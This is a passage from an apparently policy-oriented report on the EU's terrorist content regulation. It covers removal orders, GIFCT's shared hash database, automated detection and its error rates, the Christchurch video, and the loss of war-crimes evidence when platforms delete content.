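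Most interviewees wanted a clearer definition, including a majority of the officials who apply it. A few officials preferred broad wording because it gave them more flexibility. Interviewees from every group found glorification the hardest part of the definition. Some officials said their national law had no concept of glorification and that they would not know how to apply it.

Officials also said that this uncertainty made them cautious, so they ordered removal only in clear cases that would survive a court's scrutiny. One said, "We do not act against political opinions." As one would expect if the orders were sound, FRA found no court challenge to any decision under the regulation by the end of 2024, and interviewees knew of no order that a reviewing authority in another country had cancelled.

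One would also expect this if the remedies hardly worked. Some companies do not tell users that they removed a post under the regulation. A user who finds out may have to sue in a foreign court. One official whose job was to review other countries' orders admitted to not always opening the file, explaining that European states trust each other.

The interviews also show how companies could remove lawful posts. One company removes the content first and reviews it afterwards. Staff at some large platforms try to assess an order within the hour but often have to comply before they can get an explanation. Smaller companies tend to trust the authority, partly because they fear fines. If a company assumes that the authority has checked the post carefully, and the authority assumes that the company will object to a bad order, difficult cases may go unexamined.

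Muslims and Arabic speakers face a higher risk of wrongful removal, according to FRA. About 84% of the removal orders that authorities had sent through Europol's platform by March 2025 concerned jihadist content, and about 13% concerned right-wing extremism. Jihadists committed 24 of the 58 terrorist attacks in the EU in 2024, and these attacks were the deadliest, so some imbalance is reasonable. But officials also rely on lists of banned groups that contain few right-wing organisations, and they find right-wing memes harder to classify.

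Arabic also causes errors because the same word can have different meanings in different dialects. Several interviewees said that removal orders increased after the 7 October 2023 attacks on Israel and mostly targeted pro-Palestinian content. Civil society experts reported that some people had stopped posting about such subjects for fear of losing their accounts or attracting police attention.

Interviews can show how officials understand a definition and why companies obey orders they doubt, but not how many lawful posts companies removed. FRA did not claim that its interviewees were representative, and few companies agreed to take part. Officials have reason to describe their own decisions as careful, while campaigners may be more likely to notice abuses.

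Independent reviewers could settle more of this by checking a random sample of orders. This would be possible because companies must keep removed content for six months. Referrals would be harder to check, since national authorities do not have to report them.

### Criminal definitions and fast decisions

The rapporteurs feared in 2018 that the regulation would reach beyond criminal content, and the EU responded by tying it more closely to criminal offences. Several of FRA's interviewees, including officials, thought this created another problem, because officials have to apply a definition designed for trials without the information a trial provides. A criminal court hears evidence of what the accused did and intended, and the accused can answer it. An official looking at a post may know nothing about its author and has no hearing at which to find out.

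Some civil society experts proposed a definition that officials could apply without judging intent or context, such as one covering footage of beheadings. It would be quick and predictable to apply, but it would also cover news reports that included the footage, even though the current exemption protects them. It would also miss a calmly written appeal to bomb a railway station.

The finding is evidence against relying on a criminal definition alone, but Ní Aoláin and her colleagues also objected to the lack of time and of independent authorities. A judge with a day to decide could apply a criminal definition much better than a rushed police officer. The EU accepted much of their advice on the definition but little on the procedure. Slovenia has gone further by allowing only one court, in Nova Gorica, to issue removal orders, so that decisions are proportionate and consistent. Requiring a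 court order in every member state would slow removals, which could be dangerous during an attack, but an exception for emergencies would deal with that.

### The orders so far and the Commission's evaluation

Authorities issued the first removal orders in 2023 and had sent them to 13 companies by the end of that year. By the end of 2024, TikTok had received 191 orders, X 43, Facebook 33 and Instagram 23. Companies removed the content in nearly 90% of cases, according to officials. The orders are few for platforms of this size, which find and delete the vast majority of terrorist content under their own rules. Their direct effect on speech is therefore limited, and the pressure they put on companies' own moderation probably matters more.

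Authorities have also begun to use Article 5, but inconsistently. After two orders, Germany's regulator found that SoundCloud, a music-sharing service, was exposed to terrorist content. Ireland's regulator made the same finding about TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook in late 2024, after each had received at least 23 orders. One official told FRA that it is normal for a platform to host terrorist content twice.

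The European Union's *Regulation 2021/784* (2021) required the Commission to evaluate it by 7 June 2024, but the Commission scheduled the work for 2026 and asked FRA for its study as part of the preparation. FRA recommended that the Commission reconsider the reference to glorification and let companies contest a doubtful order before they remove the content. It also wanted clear rules on when authorities should use referrals, and wanted authorities to publish the number they send. These proposals take up several of the objections that Ní Aoláin and her colleagues made in 2018.

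The EU has had a new counter-terrorism agenda since February 2026, a little over five years after the one the seven rapporteurs criticised. FRA wants the Commission to evaluate the regulation again once people have used its remedies, especially the right to challenge an order in court, enough to show whether they work.

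## Automated removal, shared hash databases and the loss of evidence

Platforms use software to find much of the terrorist content they delete. It either recognises copies of banned files or classifies new material. Ní Aoláin warned that automated tools could suppress lawful speech, but she wrote much less about them than about definitions of terrorism. Other organisations made most of the detailed arguments against these tools, often citing videos of war crimes that had disappeared from YouTube.

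### Matching copies and judging new posts

Matching relies on a hash, a short code that a program computes from an image or video. Suppose an armed group films an execution and a recruiter uploads the video to a large platform:

1. A reviewer decides that the video breaks the platform's rules and labels it as terrorist content.
2. The platform's software computes the video's hash.
3. The platform adds the hash, but not the video, to a database that it shares with other companies.
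4. A second company computes a hash for each video its users upload and compares it with the database.
5. If the hashes match, the second company blocks the video, deletes it or sends it to a reviewer.

The two main kinds of hash are cryptographic and perceptual. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies. Tech Against Terrorism Europe, an EU-funded project that helps technology companies, explains that this kind of hash reveals nothing about the file's content, which is good for privacy, but that a tiny change to the file produces a completely different hash. A recruiter could evade it by trimming one second from a video, so companies mostly use perceptual hashes, which are similar when two files look similar. PDQ, a perceptual method that Meta has made freely available, turns an image into 256 bits. Meta suggests treating two images as a match if no more than 31 of those bits differ.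 Allowing more differences catches more edited copies but also matches more unrelated images.

Now suppose a news broadcaster uploads the same execution video in a report on the killing, and a war-crimes archivist uploads it with the date and place. If neither has altered the file, all three uploads have the same hash. Even if the broadcaster blurs the victim's face and adds a logo, a perceptual hash could still match. The uploads differ in the ways that matter, which are the caption, the account and the reason for posting, but the program uses none of these to compute the hash. Meta's rules permit news reporting, and the EU regulation protects journalism and research, but a company can apply those exceptions only if it has information beyond the hash match about who posted the video and why.

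Classifiers, which score each new post, can take some of this into account. A classifier might learn to distinguish a news channel's captions from a recruiter's. It can also find a propaganda video that no company has seen before, which matching cannot do. But it only estimates whether the new video breaks a rule, whereas a good match shows that someone has already judged nearly the same file.

### GIFCT and its database

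Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft announced a shared database of hashes in December 2016. In 2017, the four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) to keep terrorists and violent extremists from exploiting their services, Rasmussen (2021) told a UN conference in *Remarks from GIFCT Executive Director*. The forum took over the database.

*Regulating terrorist content on social media* reports that the shared database held more than 88,000 hashes in June 2018, and that members sometimes block matching content before anyone can see it. According to Just Security, the database held over 200,000 hashes a year later, and 13 companies had access. By 2022 GIFCT counted about two million hashes, but these came from only a few hundred thousand images and videos, because one item can have several hashes.

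Member companies add the hashes. At first they chose the material they considered the most extreme terrorist content under their own rules, not under law. GIFCT later built its shared criteria around groups on the UN Security Council's sanctions list. Most of the armed groups on that list are jihadist, so the criteria left out many far-right attackers, who often belong to no listed group. GIFCT has since added other categories, including attackers' manifestos and the footage they film themselves. Members can apply their own rules to matching content and don't have to delete all of it, though a small company with few reviewers has good reason to accept a larger company's label.

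GIFCT became a separate non-profit organisation with its own staff after 2019. This made it less dependent on any one company, but technology companies still control its governing board. Governments, academics and campaigners sit on an advisory committee. GIFCT also commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, which reported in 2021 and recommended that outsiders review the database. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* credits GIFCT with this assessment work, consulting civil society, and committing to regular reports and independent oversight. Participants in the discussion it describes wanted companies and database operators to assess the risks continuously. The initiative's members include technology companies as well as human rights groups and academics.

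These reforms address only part of the criticism from ARTICLE 19, a free expression organisation, and 38 other groups and experts. In a letter to the European Parliament while it was considering the EU regulation, they wrote that the public knew almost nothing about which content companies blocked with the database, how often the companies made mistakes, or whether anyone investigated after a removal. GIFCT now publishes the number of hashes and their categories, but outsiders still cannot tell from those totals whether a particular hash came from a recruitment film or a news report.

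Publishing the hashes would not solve this, because a hash does not show what a video contains. It would also let recruiters test whether an edited video still matched. An auditor would need to see the original files, which remain with the companies. GIFCT could give independent reviewers confidential access to a random sample and publish the share they thought the companies had mislabelled. This would measure labelling errors, but would not show whether a member had then deleted a news report containing the same footage. To check that, the reviewers would also need a sample of each company's removals.

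### The Christchurch video

The best argument for automation comes from the Christchurch attack of March 2019. The gunman killed 51 people at two mosques and broadcast 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook. Facebook said that fewer than 200 people watched live and that the video had about 4,000 views before the company removed it. But viewers had made copies. Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that its software blocked at upload.

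No team of reviewers could have worked at that speed. Even at one minute per video, 1.5 million videos would take 25,000 hours, or more than 3,000 eight-hour shifts. Each copy showed real people being murdered, and a delay of a few hours would have exposed many viewers and bereaved relatives to the footage. The victims' dignity and the risk of imitation are legitimate reasons to restrict it. Australia's eSafety Commissioner (2019) cited copycat attacks that had already happened when it ordered the blocking of eight websites that carried the Christchurch material.

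The same figures show where automation failed. Facebook's classifiers did not detect the live broadcast, and the first user report arrived 12 minutes after it ended. About 300,000 copies got past the upload filter. People had cropped the video, filmed it off a screen or edited it in other ways, and GIFCT's members eventually shared hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions. Matching was very useful once someone had identified the video, but it could not identify the attack while it was happening. It also could not remove copies from websites that refused to take part, which is why the Australian regulator turned to blocking. Blocking was even cruder, as the commissioner acknowledged being unable to review everything on the eight sites.

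GIFCT responded to Christchurch by creating a procedure for attacks whose footage spreads online, so that its members can share hashes within hours. This procedure is easier to justify than a permanent filter for all terrorist content because the companies know which video they are looking for, the harm is immediate, and almost nobody who reposts the full footage that day is preserving evidence. A journalist who needs a short extract could still wait for a human reviewer.

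Ní Aoláin objected to a law that Australia passed in about two days in April 2019, which threatened platforms and their executives with penalties for failing to control "abhorrent violent material". She and Kaye had planned to comment on the bill, but parliament passed it first, so they sent their comments afterwards. Kaye called the law "deeply problematic" in *Comments on New Australian Law on Online “Abhorrent Violent Material”* (2019). The law's penalties put companies under the same pressure to delete lawful posts that he had described in his 2018 report.

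### What Ní Aoláin wrote about automation

Her main statement on automated removal came in the October 2021 letter on the EU's counter-terrorism agenda. The agenda promoted artificial intelligence for finding terrorist content and stopping its spread. The United Nations experts wrote that such tools "may curb legitimate expressions of free speech" and that the EU had not explained how it would prevent this. They argued that every algorithm makes mistakes, and that an algorithm that removes groups and pages can also stop people from organising a protest.

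The letter also raised concerns about hashes, which were among the data the EU planned to let Europol exchange with companies. The experts objected that the plans set no specific criteria for collecting personal data or using it to develop artificial intelligence. A company that matches a hash learns that a user uploaded a banned file. If the company passes the user's IP address to the police, the archivist from the earlier example could come under suspicion as well as lose the video.

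In the letter, the experts based their concern about bias mainly on research into facial recognition. They cited a 2019 review of 189 algorithms, many of which were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one, and reasoned that similar biases could affect software that looks for terrorist content. That is plausible, but a program that compares faces works differently from one that classifies posts. The errors with Arabic dialects that officials and others described to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights are more direct evidence of unequal treatment.

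Her other UN work relates less directly to moderation. In a June 2021 speech, *Technology, Counterterrorism and Human Rights*, she warned that predictive models trained on historical data can reproduce past discrimination even if nobody intends it. She also thanked Facebook for discussing its community standards with her, but did not mention GIFCT or automated removal.

Neither did *Human rights implications of the development, use and transfer of new technologies* (2023), her report to the Human Rights Council, which concentrated on biometrics, drones and spyware. It argued, however, that a prediction by artificial intelligence should never be enough on its own to make someone a suspect, because of its "inherently probabilistic nature". She was writing about searches, arrests and surveillance by states, and her reasoning extends to moderation only up to a point, since losing a post is less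 serious than being arrested. A classifier's score may be reason enough for a reviewer to look at a post, but a poor reason to delete an account or tell the police. The report also asked technology companies to assess their effects on human rights at every stage of their operations, which would cover a shared database.

She came closer to addressing who controls such bodies in *Promotion and protection of human rights and fundamental freedoms while countering terrorism* (2019). She wrote that partnerships between governments and companies were helping to shape counter-terrorism rules, sometimes inconspicuously, and that their influence "remains underexplored". Her example was Tech Against Terrorism, which a UN counter-terrorism body helped to start. The report also examined the Global Counterterrorism Forum, a group of governments that is easy to confuse with GIFCT.

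Her 2023 United Nations study of counter-terrorism and civil society, based on 13 consultations and 108 written submissions, focused more on governments than on companies. Organisations in many countries reported that state agencies had used vague moderation powers to block them, especially if they represented minorities or criticised the government. These reports show that the abuse is widespread, but not how often it occurs or how much of it involves automated tools.

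Her criticism of filters comes mainly from letters she wrote with others. According to EDRi, she and her co-authors argued in the 2018 letter on the EU regulation that upload filters would deny users due process and that states, not companies, should be responsible for deciding the limits on expression. The EU dropped the duty to filter, but some officials and civil society experts told FRA that the regulation had still encouraged companies to focus more on terrorist content, which has meant more automated detection.

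### How errors grow with scale

A classifier can be highly accurate and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. If a platform receives 10 million posts in a day, of which 10,000 are terrorist content, a classifier that correctly labels 99% of each kind of post will flag 9,900 terrorist posts and 99,900 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 terrorist posts | 9,900 | 100 |
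| 9,990,000 other posts | 99,900 | 9,890,100 |

The classifier flags 109,800 posts, and only 9% of them are terrorist content. Other posts are so much more common that the 1% wrongly flagged far outnumber all the terrorist posts. If the platform deleted everything flagged, it would remove about ten lawful posts for each terrorist one.

The company could ask people to check the flagged posts. At two minutes each, this would take 3,660 hours, or about 460 eight-hour shifts, for one day's posts. It could also require a higher score before flagging a post. Suppose the stricter setting catches 8,000 of the terrorist posts and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others. The platform would wrongly flag 999 posts, and about 89% of what it flagged would be terrorist content. But it would miss 2,000 terrorist posts instead of 100.

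A claim that a classifier is "99% accurate" is not enough to estimate how many lawful posts a company deletes. Outsiders would also need to know how common terrorist content is on the platform, what score triggers deletion, and how many flagged posts human moderators review.

Matching, by contrast, is seldom wrong about what a file contains if the match is sound and the file was correctly labelled. But if a reviewer wrongly labels a human rights group's video as propaganda and shares the hash, every member that relies on the label may repeat the error. If 13 companies each delete 500 copies, one bad decision leads to 6,500 removals. Each user would have to appeal separately unless the first company corrected the label and the others acted on the correction. A company that grants an appeal should therefore review the shared hash as well as restore the post.

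### Vanished evidence of war crimes

Syrians uploaded a vast number of videos during the civil war, and many showed air strikes, executions and the aftermath of chemical attacks. The Syrian Archive saves copies of such material for investigators and checks whether the originals are still online. By the time of ARTICLE 19's letter, it had reported that YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 of its videos. By June 2020, about a fifth of the nearly 1.75 million YouTube videos it had saved were no longer available.

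Human Rights Watch carried out a similar check in 2020 on material it had cited as evidence in its reports. Of 5,396 posts, photographs and videos, 619 (about 11%) had disappeared. The sample is smaller, but the losses are in one way more worrying because the organisation's researchers had already judged these items relevant to their investigations.

Neither count measures the errors of automated removal, because a missing video may have broken a rule on graphic violence or copyright, or its uploader may have deleted it out of fear. Platforms often do not give the reason. The counts also exclude videos that a filter blocked at upload, since an archive cannot save what never appeared. They do show that a great deal of useful material disappears and that investigators cannot rely on platforms to keep it.

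Courts can use such videos as evidence. In August 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, over the killing of 33 people in and around Benghazi. The warrant relied on videos that appeared to show him shooting prisoners or ordering others to shoot them. His own brigade's media centre had posted some of the footage on Facebook. Gunmen killed al-Werfalli in 2021 before he stood trial, so no court decided how much weight to give the videos.

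The case also shows a limit of the usual proposal to exempt journalists and archivists from removal. Sometimes the most valuable copy is the one the perpetrators post, because it can help show who filmed a killing and who wanted to publicise it. A platform has good reason to take that copy down, and even a perfect classifier would remove it. Investigators therefore need the platform to keep the file after removing it from public view.

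### Keeping what platforms remove

Independent archives already keep some of this material. They download a video, record where and when they found it, and compute a cryptographic hash so they can later prove that nobody has altered their copy. This works well for public videos if an archivist finds them in time, which is difficult when a filter removes a post within minutes. A copy may also lack information that only the platform holds, such as the time of upload and the account's other activity.

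The EU regulation requires companies to keep removed content and related data for six months, and a court or authority can extend that period for as long as a legal challenge to the removal continues. Article 6 allows companies to keep the material for such challenges, for users' complaints, and for preventing, investigating or prosecuting terrorist offences. These rules protect a user who wants a post restored, but they are much less useful for investigating war crimes. Under the six-month limit, Libyan investigators would have had to act quickly, because the killings in the al-Werfalli warrant began in June 2016, more than a year before the court issued it.

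The duty also covers only content that a company removes under an order or through measures that the regulation requires. Most removals fall outside it, including voluntary removals after a match in GIFCT's database. A platform could therefore have to preserve an execution video that the police order it to remove, but not one that its own software finds first.

Human Rights Watch proposed an independent body that would preserve such material and decide who may see it. The body would have to hold footage of victims and personal data about uploaders, some of whom could be in danger if their government obtained their names. Those risks are a good reason to limit access and to keep only content that plausibly shows a serious crime, but a weaker reason to delete the footage altogether, because victims' families may later need it to prove what happened.
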